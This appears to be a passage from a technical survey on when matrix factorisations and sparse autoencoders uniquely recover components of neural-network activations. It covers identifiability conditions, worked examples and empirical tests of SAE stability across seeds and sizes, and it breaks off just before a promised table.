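The data alone do not determine the components, because replacing $C$ and $D$ with $CQ$ and $Q^{-1}D$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, gives the same product. Researchers call this rotation ambiguity, although $Q$ may also stretch and shear. Each method in the comparison above therefore adds an assumption to the mixing model. An assumption such as non-negativity helps if it rules out most choices of $Q$. Choices that only reorder or rescale the components always remain, and a factorisation is identifiable if no other choices remain.

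In their 2018 survey, Fu and colleagues make this definition depend on a criterion, such as minimising squared error with non-negative factors. If true factors $C$ and $D$ produced the data, the model is identifiable under the criterion when every optimal solution matches $C$ and $D$ up to order and scale. The same table can be identifiable under one criterion but not another.

The survey illustrates why identifiability matters by comparing two methods of finding five topics in 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model with no known guarantee of identifiability, put words about a strike at General Motors and a school shooting in Arkansas into the same topic. A method with such a guarantee gave each story its own topic. The methods also differ in other ways, and the survey compares their topics only by eye, so the example cannot show that the guarantee caused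 the better separation.

### Inputs that contain a single component

The simplest useful condition is separability, which requires each component to appear alone in at least one input. The first two inputs of the three-neuron example satisfy it. When separability holds and there is no noise, the components are rows of the table, and the analyst only has to identify which ones.

A row is mixed if it is a sum of non-negative multiples of the other rows, and pure otherwise. For example, (4, 3, 3) is mixed because it is twice (2, 0, 1) plus (0, 3, 1). The row (2, 0, 1) is pure because it is zero on neuron 2, where the other two rows are both positive. Testing every row this way is slow for a large table, so Fu and colleagues also describe versions that solve for all the rows at once.

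Some pixels in an aerial image show only one material, so remote-sensing researchers relied on separability before Donoho and Stodden named it. In topic models, the assumption is usually that each topic has an "anchor word" that no other topic uses. Separability is harder to defend for language model activations. A token has a spelling, a position and a grammatical role as well as a meaning, so probably few activation vectors contain only one component.

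### Inputs that are all mixtures

The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker than separability. It allows every input to be a mixture, as long as the mixtures are varied enough. With three components, the proportions in each input can be drawn as a point in a triangle. A corner is a pure input, and a point on a side is an input that lacks one component. Separability requires an input at every corner. The weaker condition requires that a string pulled tight around all the points enclose the largest circle that fits in the triangle. The string may touch that circle only at the midpoints of the triangle's sides.

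Suppose six inputs each mix two of the three components in the ratio 70:30, with one input for every choice and order of the two. The string then crosses each corner of the triangle where one component makes up 70% of the mixture. No point on the circle has more than two-thirds of any component, so the circle fits inside the string and the condition holds. With a ratio of 60:40, the string crosses each corner at 60% and cuts through the circle, so the condition fails.

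This matters because a second triangle can then be mistaken for the true one. If no component exceeds 60 per cent in any input, an upside-down triangle with its sides along the 60 per cent lines also encloses all six points, and its area is only 64 per cent of the true triangle's. With 70:30 mixtures, the corresponding upside-down triangle has 121 per cent of the true triangle's area. An analyst who picks the smallest enclosing triangle would therefore choose the wrong one in the first case and the true one in the second.

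For any number of components, the definition uses cones. The cone of a set of vectors is everything that one can make by adding them in non-negative amounts. Under separability, the cone of the rows of $C$ contains every non-negative vector. The sufficiently scattered condition only requires it to contain the round cone

$$\Bigl\{c\ge 0:\ \sum_h c_h\ \ge\ \sqrt{k-1}\,\|c\|\Bigr\},$$

which touches every face of the region of non-negative vectors. A second, more technical requirement is that the cone of the rows does not fit inside a rotated copy of that region.

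The condition still requires exact zeros, since each component must be completely absent from at least $k-1$ inputs, as Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) note in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*. It is also hard to verify, because it concerns the true coefficients, which the analyst doesn't have, and checking it is NP-hard in general even for a known matrix.

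### When neither factor may be negative

The main theorem for NMF, as stated in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022), covers exact factorisations in which $k$ equals the rank of $X$. Such a factorisation is unique up to order and scale if the rows of $C$ (one per input) and the columns of $D$ (one per neuron) are both sufficiently scattered. This condition requires the components to be absent from enough neurons as well as from enough inputs.

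With two components, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Each component must appear in some input without the other, and must affect some neuron that the other does not. The original three-neuron table meets the condition because its first two inputs each contain only one component, a different one in each, while neuron 1 responds only to the first component and neuron 2 only to the second. NMF therefore has a single solution for that table, apart from order and scale.

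Now let the inputs contain the same two components in the amounts (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The components still meet their half of the condition, but no input is pure, and two different pairs of non-negative factors give the same table:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3&3\\2&3&2\\2&6&3\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&3&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&3&3\\2&6&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

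In the second version, the first and last inputs are pure and the middle one is a third of each component. There is a continuous range of solutions between the two versions. The first component can be any mixture of (2, 0, 1) and (4, 3, 3), and the second, independently, any mixture of (0, 3, 1) and (2, 6, 3). Adding even a million more inputs with proportions between 2:1 and 1:2 would not narrow this range.

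Gillis and Rajkó also give a necessary condition for uniqueness that applies to any number of components. If one component is present in every input that contains another, the factorisation is not unique. Suppose one component stands for dogs and another for labradors, and every input with the labrador component also has the dog component. Subtracting a small fraction of each input's labrador amount from its dog amount, and adding the same fraction of the dog pattern to the labrador pattern, leaves the product $CD$ unchanged. No entry becomes negative if the fraction is small enough. General and specific concepts often co-occur in this way, and NMF then cannot determine how much of the general pattern belongs to the specific one. By the same argument, the factorisation is not unique when one component affects every neuron that another does.

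### When components may be negative

Semi-NMF drops the non-negativity constraint on $D$, and pure inputs are then no longer enough. On the original three rows, this is an exact fit:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&3&1\\4&3&3\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.1\\0&1\\2&1.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&-0.3&0.9\\0&3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Semi-NMF without a further criterion is never identifiable when there are two or more linearly independent components, because the components can change while the reconstruction stays the same. For example, a tenth of the second component can be subtracted from the first if each input's coefficient on the second increases by a tenth of its coefficient on the first. The fraction could also be 1 or 50, because the coefficients only grow and so stay non-negative. A low error from a semi-NMF fit to activations is therefore no evidence that its components are the only ones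 that fit.

One possible criterion is minimum volume, which prefers components that enclose the data as tightly as possible. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, use the version

$$\min_{C,D}\ \det(DD^{\mathsf T})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad X=CD,\quad C\ge 0,\quad \sum_i c_{ih}=1\ \text{ for every } h.$$

With two components, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram they span. The last constraint fixes each component's scale, since otherwise the analyst could shrink the components and enlarge the coefficients. Under this criterion, the solution is unique if $C$ is sufficiently scattered and $D$ has full rank, meaning that no component is a combination of the others. $D$ needs no zeros and may have negative entries.

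Earlier versions required the amounts in each input to sum to one. This requirement is natural for topic shares in a document but not for activations, and the usual way of rescaling data to meet it works only if the components are non-negative. The 2017 version instead requires each component's amounts to sum to one across inputs. This loses no generality, because the scale of a component is arbitrary.

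On the original rows, minimum volume rejects the rival with −0.3, whose parallelogram has 15 per cent more area than the true components' parallelogram. On the mixed rows, it wrongly selects the rival components (4, 3, 3) and (2, 6, 3), because they span only a third of the true area. This does not contradict the theorem, because the mixed rows do not satisfy the sufficiently scattered condition, which Barbarino and colleagues note is the same as separability when there are only two components. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) proposes spreading out the coefficients instead of tightening the components, but this doesn't avoid the problem, since the two criteria have the same solutions for exact data.

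Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) take another approach in *Convex Efficient Coding*. They study an autoencoder with non-negative hidden activations that must reconstruct the data exactly while keeping the squares of its activations and weights small. They prove a necessary and sufficient condition for each hidden neuron to encode at most one true component, with every component encoded by at least one neuron. They believe this is the first such condition for a form of semi-NMF.

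The condition is that when the amounts of two components are plotted against each other, after subtracting their averages, the shape that the points span must contain a certain ellipse. This is easiest to satisfy when the points fill a rectangle, so that one component can take its lowest and highest values at any value of the other. If high amounts of one never occur with low amounts of the other, a corner is missing and the optimal network may mix the two. The shape of the ellipse depends on the variances and correlation of the amounts and on the angle between the components. The same amounts can therefore be sufficient to recover components at right angles but not components that point in similar or opposite directions, or the reverse.

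### When only some components are determined

A factorisation that is not unique as a whole can still contain components that appear in every solution. Gillis and Rajkó prove that a component is determined if some input contains only that component and the other $k-1$ components remain linearly independent when restricted to the neurons where that component is zero.

One of their examples, transposed, has three components and five neurons:

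$$D=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1&0&0\\2&3&1&2&1\\2&1&3&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each component also occurs alone in one input. The first component is zero on neurons 4 and 5, where the other two have the values (2, 1) and (2, 2). These two vectors are linearly independent, so the first component is determined. The other two components are not determined, because each affects every neuron that the first one does.

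If the analyst had not recorded neuron 5, the data would no longer determine even the first component. The only remaining neuron where that component is zero is neuron 4, and the other two components both have the value 2 there. The data would then have another exact factorisation, with the components (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2). The original first component, (2, 1, 1, 0), is the sum of the first two of these. Whether the data determine a component can therefore depend on which neurons the analyst includes.

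This example also shows a weakness of testing uniqueness by making small changes to a solution. Without neuron 5, every factorisation close to the original still contains (2, 1, 1, 0), and the rival is too far away for small changes to reach. Restarting the algorithm from random points can find such a rival, which would prove that the solution is not unique, but even if all the restarts agree, they may have missed other solutions. Chemists have developed methods that map the whole set of solutions, but Gillis and Rajkó report working algorithms for at most four components. The factorisations of language models in earlier sections have between 100 and several million components.

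### Noise

The results so far assume an exact factorisation. Barbarino and colleagues point out that, for any noise level above zero, some tables satisfy the sufficiently scattered condition but have a minimum-volume solution far from the true factorisation. But they show that recovery is stable if the inputs satisfy the condition by some margin.

In the triangle, the spare room is how far the circle can expand before it crosses the string, ignoring any part of the circle outside the triangle. With the six 70:30 mixtures, the circle can grow to only 1.1 times its original radius. With 90:10 mixtures it can grow to 1.7 times, and with pure inputs to twice the original radius, where it passes through the corners.

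When there is spare room and the noise is low enough, the theorem's bound on the error in the components is proportional to the square root of the noise, so reducing the noise a hundredfold reduces the bound only tenfold. With pure inputs, the bound is proportional to the noise itself. The maximum noise for which the theorem holds falls to zero as the spare room disappears. It also falls when the components are nearly linearly dependent.

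The theorem is difficult to apply to a particular layer of a network because the paper doesn't give values for some of the constants, and because noise is measured by the worst-fitting input rather than the average. The few tokens with very large activations that disrupted Liu and Han's ICA fits could therefore determine the noise level for a whole table.

### Independent amounts

ICA requires the true amounts of different components to be statistically independent, and at most one of them to follow a Gaussian distribution, but it does not require zeros or positive numbers. If the components are also linearly independent, which means there can be no more of them than there are neurons, the data determine them up to order, scale and sign.

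Gaussian amounts are a problem because of their symmetry. If two independent amounts have standard Gaussian distributions, the probability density of a pair of values depends only on the pair's distance from the origin. Any rotation of the axes therefore gives two new amounts that are also independent and standard Gaussian, so the data cannot determine which axes are the original ones. A single Gaussian component doesn't cause this problem because there is no second Gaussian component to mix it with.

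In the coin-flip example from the account of FastICA, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives amounts that are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is ±1.41 the other is zero. Only the original axes (or a relabelling of them) give independent amounts.

The theorem assumes the full probability distribution is known, so ICA can only approximate the components from a finite sample. It also assumes the components are independent, which is a strong requirement for text. For example, a component for program code and one for indentation would tend to occur together, so the theorem would not guarantee that ICA can recover them.

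If the mixing is nonlinear, independence does not determine the components. For example, one can plot two independent standard Gaussian amounts as a point in the plane, then rotate each point around the origin by an angle that increases with the point's radius. Each ring of points rotates without changing its radius, so the distribution stays the same and the new coordinates are again independent and Gaussian. Yet each new coordinate is a nonlinear mixture of both original amounts. The same construction works for other continuous distributions if one first stretches each axis to make its amounts standard Gaussian.

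Nonlinear ICA therefore needs additional assumptions, such as a restricted kind of mixing, or extra information, such as time or class labels across which the distributions of the component amounts vary.

### Sparse amounts

Sparse dictionary learning allows more components than neurons, in which case the components cannot all be linearly independent. The classical results replace the requirement of linear independence with a limit on how many components each input contains.

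Suppose first that the analyst knows the components and wants only the amounts. If every set of $2s$ components is linearly independent, an input cannot have two different descriptions that each use at most $s$ components. Subtracting one description from the other would give a nontrivial combination of at most $2s$ components equal to zero, which linear independence rules out.

In the example of three colours and two neurons, any two of the arrows are linearly independent but all three add up to zero, so the guarantee covers only one colour at a time. It can fail with two colours, since one unit of red plus one of green gives the same activations as minus one unit of blue. Requiring the amounts to be nonnegative rules out this alternative.

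If the components are unknown too, they can be recovered geometrically. When each input contains two components, all the inputs with the same pair lie in one plane through the origin. With enough inputs, the plane can be identified, since three random vectors in a large space would almost never lie in one. Two planes that share a component meet in a line, which gives that component's direction. A classical version of this theorem requires at least $s+1$ inputs for every possible set of $s$ components. With 100 components, three at a time, there are 161,700 sets, so that comes to 646,800 inputs. For a dictionary of several thousand components with 50 active at a time, no data set could contain every combination. These conditions are sufficient, so recovery may be possible with far less data, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

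### What optimal sparse dictionaries look like

Much of this theory assumes that a sparse process generated the data. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) makes no assumption about the data and asks what properties components must have to be an optimum of the usual objective, squared error plus an L1 penalty on non-negative coefficients.

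For two components at an angle $\theta$, let $\bar c_{i2}$ be the amount of the second component in input $i$ minus its average. At an optimum, $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and the largest value of

$$\frac{\bar c_{i2}}{\bigl|\min_j \bar c_{j2}\bigr|}$$

among the inputs that don't contain the first component. The same must hold with the two components exchanged. The ratio is −1 when the second component is at its lowest amount, which is usually zero.

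The condition rules out having separate components for dogs and labradors. In every input without the dog component, the labrador component is zero too, so the ratio is always −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two components point in the same direction and are really one. An optimal dictionary must represent such a hierarchy differently. It can have a component for each breed and none for dogs in general, which is called feature splitting, or it can keep a dog component that is inactive for labradors, which is called feature absorption. In one real SAE, for example, a component for words that start with S does not respond to the word "short".

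The sparsity penalty would produce these patterns even if the network had separate directions for "dog" and "labrador", so they are not evidence that the network itself lacks general concepts.

The objective also explains why components keep splitting as dictionaries grow. Suppose an input contains one unit each of two components at right angles, so the coefficients sum to 2. A new component pointing directly at this input would give the same reconstruction with a coefficient of only 1.41 (the length of the diagonal), and so a lower penalty. With an unlimited number of components, the best dictionary has a separate component for every direction in which data lie. The true components may therefore be optimal for a dictionary of the right size but not for a larger one.

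Some components come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Dorrell shows that when data vary along a single line and the penalty is weak, the best dictionary has one component if the variable is at its extreme value more than half the time. Otherwise it has two, one for each side of the median. Other researchers had already found such pairs among the most frequently active components of SAEs trained on Gemma 2.

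Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active components, he found no violations in about 14 million ordered pairs. Violations appeared when he applied the same SAE to French text, German text or program code, and became more common at layers further from layer 8. For example, one component responded to French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia, it was active on many more tokens, including every token where a particular grammatical component was active, so the two formed a hierarchy. An SAE can thus be close to optimal for its training data but not for other data from the same model. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so passing it does not prove that a dictionary is optimal, let alone unique.

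### Unique components and the model's own

Components are unique only under a constraint, and different constraints can give different components for the same table. Ignoring differences in order, scale and sign, the original three-neuron table has exactly one non-negative factorisation with two components, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), and exactly one SVD with two components, along (10, 9, 8) and (10, −12, 1). The SVD is unique because the table's two non-zero singular values, 6.48 and 2.65, are different. Both factorisations fit the table without error.

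Whether the NMF or SVD components describe what the network uses depends on the next layer's weights, which are not in the table. If the next layer takes input only from neuron 2, as in the earlier example, it depends on only the second NMF component but on both SVD components. If it instead weights the three neurons by 10, 9 and 8, it depends on only the first SVD component but on both NMF components. The activations are identical in the two cases, so we cannot distinguish the cases using a theorem about $X$ alone.

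Dorrell and colleagues describe the same gap for whole networks. Many networks can compute the same function, and their internal activity may have little in common. For example, adding neurons with no connection to the output changes the activations but not the function. These neurons could contribute a component that meets every condition for identifiability but has no effect on the network's output.

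They also show that the link is closer when training penalises large activations and weights, which makes useless neurons stop activating. For a family of such problems, every optimal network has the same table of similarities between inputs, with some exceptions. If activations must also be non-negative and the neurons' responses differ enough, every optimal network has the same individual neurons, apart from their order. These results apply to networks that reach the global optimum of a known objective, and most of the proofs require more neurons than data points, whereas a language model has only thousands of neurons in a layer and trains on trillions of tokens.

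## Controlled tests: known components, untrained networks and repeated runs

Nobody knows the true components of a real network's activations, or whether any exist, so the fitted components can't be checked against them. In controlled tests, an experimenter can instead build data from components chosen in advance, run a method on an untrained network, or fit the same data twice and compare the results.

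### Data with known components

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) generated data from 4,096 random directions in a space of 512 dimensions. Each input was the sum of eight directions, in amounts between 0 and 1, and some directions occurred far more often than others. A second data set had 1,024 families of one parent and two children, in which a child never occurred without its parent. They trained 468 top-k SAEs, varying the total number of components from 128 to the true number of directions and the limit on components per input from 1 to 32. Here $s$ stands for this limit, because $k$ stands for the total number of components.

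A direction counted as recovered if some component had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). SAEs that were too small to represent all the directions still recovered many of the most common ones. The limit $s$ had to be roughly right but did not need to be exactly eight. Setting it far too low harmed the coefficients most. A component could have a counterpart in SAEs of other sizes but be active on different inputs.

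A small example shows why a low limit gives wrong components as well as missing ones. Suppose two neurons carry the components (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two inputs contain only the first component, one contains only the second, and one contains both. With $s=1$, the true components rebuild the first three inputs exactly but only half of the last, for a squared error of 1. The pair (1, 0) and (0.53, 0.85) has an error of only 0.38. Its second component is tilted towards the first, so it can approximate the input that contains both, and the first component is not active on that input. Both pairs are equally sparse, so an analyst who compares error and sparsity will prefer the wrong one.

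If the limit is too high, the wrong components can fit the data as well as the true ones. With $s=2$, the true components fit all four inputs exactly, but so do (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1), which are both needed even for an input that contains only one true component. A top-k SAE's objective does not reward using fewer components than the limit, so it does not favour the true pair.

In both cases the wrong components are no longer at right angles. According to Peng and colleagues, David Chanin and co-authors found that a wrongly set limit makes the components of SAEs correlated in this way, and suggested using the angles between components to tune the limit. This depends on the true components being nearly at right angles, as random directions in a large space are, but a network's components may not be.

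Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, used images for a test that is closer to practice. They made twelve sets of 2,000 collages, each showing four different objects from a pool of 9 to 20. They passed the collages through trained vision networks and factorised the activations into as many components as there were objects. For each object, they found the component and threshold that best separated collages with the object from those without it. Ten standard methods, including PCA, ICA, semi-NMF and three kinds of SAE, averaged between 76 and 84 per cent accuracy.

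These figures are less impressive than they look. If all objects are equally common, a detector that always outputs "absent" is right 56 per cent of the time with 9 objects and 80 per cent with 20. The test also checks only the coefficients, so a component can pass even if its direction mixes several objects. The experimenters know what is in the pictures but not how the network represents it, so a failure could mean either that the method missed a component or that the network had no separate component for that object.

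### Untrained networks

People may be able to name a network's components for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Researchers can control for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and keeping everything else the same: the texts, the layer, the SAE settings, and the procedure for describing components and scoring the descriptions. Any structure that remains comes from the text, the architecture or the method.

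There is good reason to expect some interpretable components even in an untrained network. The simplest untrained language model gives every word a random vector and represents a text as the sum of its words' vectors. This is the mixing model, with words as the components and word counts as the coefficients. The coefficients are sparse because most texts use a tiny part of the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could recover a component for each common word, and the description "texts that contain the word *dog*" would predict exactly when that component is active. An untrained transformer (the usual architecture of language models) mixes the vectors in more complicated ways, but it also starts from one random vector per token.

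A high interpretability score on an untrained network implies that components can score well by only copying patterns in the text. The trained network's components may still be meaningful, because a trained network may represent words as well as more abstract things. The gap between the two networks' scores is the useful number. If there is no gap, the trained network's score is no evidence that training produced its components.

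Some components would show the difference between trained and untrained networks better than others. Peng and colleagues list example texts for the components of an SAE trained on the output of gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. One component is active on a sentence about percent daily values and a 2,000-calorie diet, which recurs in the data almost word for word. A network with random weights could produce that component too, since identical texts have identical vectors. Another component is active on titles about cheese in English, French and Japanese. With random weights, "cheese" and "fromage" would have unrelated vectors, so the SAE would have no common direction to find. The two components may still get similar scores for how easily people can describe them.

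### Repeated runs

SAE training starts from random weights, so the simplest way to check a component is to train again with a different random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 components each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

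The components of two SAEs come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once with the decoder directions (the rows of $D$) and once with the encoder directions that measure each component. A component counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of components passed. The figure was 30 per cent for SAEs with about 131,000 components trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

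The similarities formed two clusters, one of components with close counterparts and one of components whose partners were nearly unrelated to them. The share of components without a counterpart fell only slowly as runs were added. With nine SAEs instead of two, about 35 per cent of the components in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. The curve that best fitted this decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that a few more runs would not find counterparts for all of them.

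The overlap fell with larger SAEs and higher $s$, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, it was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for top-k SAEs, which may help explain why earlier studies of smaller SAEs with that penalty found that over 90 per cent of components were shared.

Unshared components can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each component, then scored how well the description picked out the texts on which the component was active. Components found in more runs had higher scores on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these, which scored 0.865 out of 1, was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on fragments of words, so an analyst with only the second SAE would not have found the citation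 component. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues found the same instability in vision networks and proposed a remedy. In an ordinary SAE, a component may point anywhere, including in directions where there are no data. An archetypal SAE requires every component to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors would be too slow, so they first summarise the data by 32,000 k-means centroids, the rows of a table $P$. The components are then

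$$D = WP+\Lambda,\qquad W\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_{hj}=1 .$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$. In the "relaxed" version, it also adjusts a small correction $\Lambda$ that lets components move slightly outside the range of the averages.

Each method was fitted to the vision network DINOv2 four times with different seeds. Components from different runs were then paired, and their cosine similarities were averaged. Convex NMF, one of the methods compared, also builds its components from averages of the data.

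| Method | Average similarity between runs | Variation explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k SAE | 0.542 | 89.5 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3 |

The older factorisation methods were stable but fitted poorly, while the relaxed archetypal SAE was about as stable as they were and fitted about as well as a top-k SAE. (These averages are not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's percentages, which count components above a threshold.)

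Part of the agreement between runs may come from the starting point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, $W$ begins as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each component starts at one particular centroid. If several runs use the same centroids, they start from the same components whatever the seed, and may stay close for that reason alone. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from the same random seed. They therefore doubt an earlier finding that SAEs on neighbouring layers have matching components.

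The tests with outside reference points are better evidence for the archetypal constraint. On the collages, archetypal SAEs reached 94 to 96 per cent accuracy, far above the other methods. Fel and colleagues also compared components with the weights that a network's last layer uses to recognise each class of image, which are directions the network certainly uses. With about 32,000 components, the average similarity between a class and its closest component was 0.17 for a top-k SAE on the network ConvNeXt and 0.56 for the loosest archetypal version. With 512 components, however, the same archetypal version scored only 0.12, while the top-k SAE scored 0.17.

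### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of an SAE affects its components more systematically than changing the seed does. In feature splitting, narrower components replace a broad one as the SAE grows. In feature absorption, the broad component remains but does not activate on some of the inputs it should cover.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on gemini-embedding-2's vectors for a large collection of texts. They then gave each SAE the model's vectors for single English words and compared which components were active on words that start with "a". In the SAE with 512 components, one component was active on nearly all of these words, including 96 per cent of those that start with "ab" and 88 per cent of those that start with "ap". With 2,048 components, the best component for "a" covered only 24 per cent of the "ab" words and 34 per cent of the "ap" words, and separate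 components for "ab" and "ap" covered most of the rest. With 131,072 components, a component for "a" again covered most of both groups (95 and 93 per cent), alongside components for "ab" and "ap".

They explain the sequence by describing a component in a small SAE as a "molecule", a mixture of several true components, or "atoms". Suppose the true components are *pet*, *cat* and *dog*, at right angles to one another, and every input is either *pet* + *cat* or *pet* + *dog*. If the SAE has only one component for these inputs, the best fit is a mixture of all three, mostly *pet*, which is active on every input. With two components, it can use one for *pet* + *cat* and one for *pet* + *dog*. This fits the inputs exactly, but no component is active on all pets. With three, it can represent *pet*, *cat* and *dog* separately, which works better when the amount of *pet* varies independently of the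 other two, because the fixed mixtures then no longer fit.

The separate solution needs two active components per input, while the mixtures need one, so a low limit $s$ favours the mixtures however large the SAE is. Consistent with this, the dip in the "a" component disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the small SAEs the same limit as the largest ones.

This is compatible with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary cannot have one component for dogs in general and another for labradors, because the two results concern different objectives. Dorrell's includes an L1 penalty, which is larger for two components that are active together than for a single combined one. A top-k SAE limits how many components are active but does not penalise how strongly they are active. If the limit allows both components, merging them does not improve the objective. Splitting and absorption therefore depend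 on how an analyst enforces sparsity as well as on the network.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues build these ideas into a theory that makes predictions. It starts from a single postulate, a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. For every possible input $x$, the network's vector is

$$f(x)=\sum_{h=1}^{M}c_h(x)\,d_h ,$$

where the $M$ components $d_h$ have length one, no coefficient is negative, and at most $S$ of the coefficients are non-zero. The components must also be distinct enough for the coefficients to be readable from $f(x)$. Formally, there is a fixed $\gamma>0$ such that any combination $v$ of up to $2S$ components satisfies

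$$\Bigl\|\sum_h v_hd_h\Bigr\|\ \ge\ \gamma\,\|v\| ,$$

so no such combination can nearly cancel out.

The first theorem concerns rival dictionaries that also reproduce $f$ exactly and meet the same kind of condition. Classical uniqueness theorems compare only dictionaries with the same $M$ and $S$. This one lets the rival have any number of components $k$ and any limit $s$, and excludes three possibilities:

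- A rival with the same size and limit ($k=M$, $s=S$) must be the same dictionary in a different order.
- No rival of any size can have a lower limit ($s<S$).
- No smaller rival ($k<M$) can manage with less than twice the limit ($s<2S$).

If a model had 10,000 atomic components and used at most 50 per input, an exact dictionary with even 9,999 components would need at least 100 of them for at least one input. The theorem does not rule out other dictionaries that have more than 10,000 components and use at most 50 per input.

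The proof assumes richness, which means that every set of $S$ components must occur together, in amounts varied enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces can contain all the resulting combinations. Any subspace spanned by $S$ true components must then lie inside one spanned by $s$ of the rival's components, and counting these overlaps gives the result. Richness applies to all possible inputs, not just those in a data set, so it may hold for combinations of subjects that nobody has written about. It fails if one component can never occur without another. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, used AI for the final versions, and supply machine-checked proofs in Lean.

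An SAE in practice is too small, fits only approximately and sees only some of the possible inputs. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_h$ be the share of training inputs that contain component $h$, and number the components from the most to the least common. A dictionary with $k<M$ components and the correct limit, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible, approximately recovers every component for which

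$$p_h\ \ge\ \beta\sum_{j=k+1}^{M}p_j .$$

The right-hand side is a constant times the combined frequency of all components that don't fit in the dictionary. Common components meet this condition first, and more meet it as $k$ grows. The theorem also requires that no component almost always appears alongside another and that the amounts vary over their full range.

A third theorem by Peng and colleagues extends recovery to families, such as one in which *pet* is the parent of *cat* and *dog*. The directions are then not fully determined, because part of the *pet* pattern can move into or out of the *dog* pattern. A large enough dictionary still has components that are active on the right inputs for the parent and for each child.

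### Tests on SAEs from 512 to 131,072 components

The theorems give three predictions: small and large SAEs should share components, SAEs trained on different data should share the components that are common in both datasets, and large SAEs should contain both broad and narrow components. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using about 90 million texts. They repeatedly doubled the number of components, from 512 to 131,072, and raised the limit $s$ from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew. They counted two components as matching if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

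When components were matched by direction, 72.6 per cent of those in the Gemini SAEs of size 4,096 and 69.4 per cent of those in the Nemotron SAEs of the same size had a match in all five larger SAEs. When components were matched by the inputs on which they were active, the figures were 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. Common components were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts, though this tendency was weak in the smallest SAEs.

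For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 components on five collections of text: the full data, the parts with and without material from Wikipedia, and two parts made by randomly dividing the source data sets. Between 26 and 59 per cent of components matched across pairs of collections. For PCA the share was mostly 0 per cent and never above 15. Some of this overlap is expected, because the full collection contains the other four. PCA is also a weak baseline, because its components must stay at right angles, so a small change in how much variation one pattern explains can rotate many of them. A comparison with k-means centroids, which have no such constraint, would have been a harder test for the SAEs.

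The third test used labels from outside the model: the first one or two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each label, Peng and colleagues chose the component and threshold that best predicted it on half of the data, then measured accuracy on the other half. Average accuracy at every level was highest with about 65,000 or 131,000 components. Larger SAEs have more components to choose from, which could by itself raise the score, but the return of the broad "a" component is more specific evidence for the theory. The results also depended on the input. No SAE could reliably detect a city's continent from its name alone, so the researchers embedded questions that asked which continent the city was in.

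Many more components persisted than the theory guarantees. If the frequency of the $j$th most common component is proportional to $1/j^2$, the recovery principle guarantees a number of components proportional to $\sqrt{k}$. The square root of 4,096 is 64, and Peng and colleagues found nearly 3,000 persistent components at that size. They acknowledge that the guarantee is weak. The theory predicts that a persistent set exists and which components belong to it, but a much lower percentage than the observed 70 per cent would also have been consistent with it.

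### How persistence fits with the seed results

Seventy per cent persistence is compatible with 30 per cent agreement between seeds because the two figures measure different things. The 70 per cent is a share of a small SAE. The 2,974 Gemini components that persist from size 4,096 make up just over 2 per cent of an SAE with 131,072 components, so most of the large SAE could change with the seed without affecting the persistence figure.

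Peng and colleagues also retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with a different random seed. The table shows the number and share of each SAE's components that had a match.

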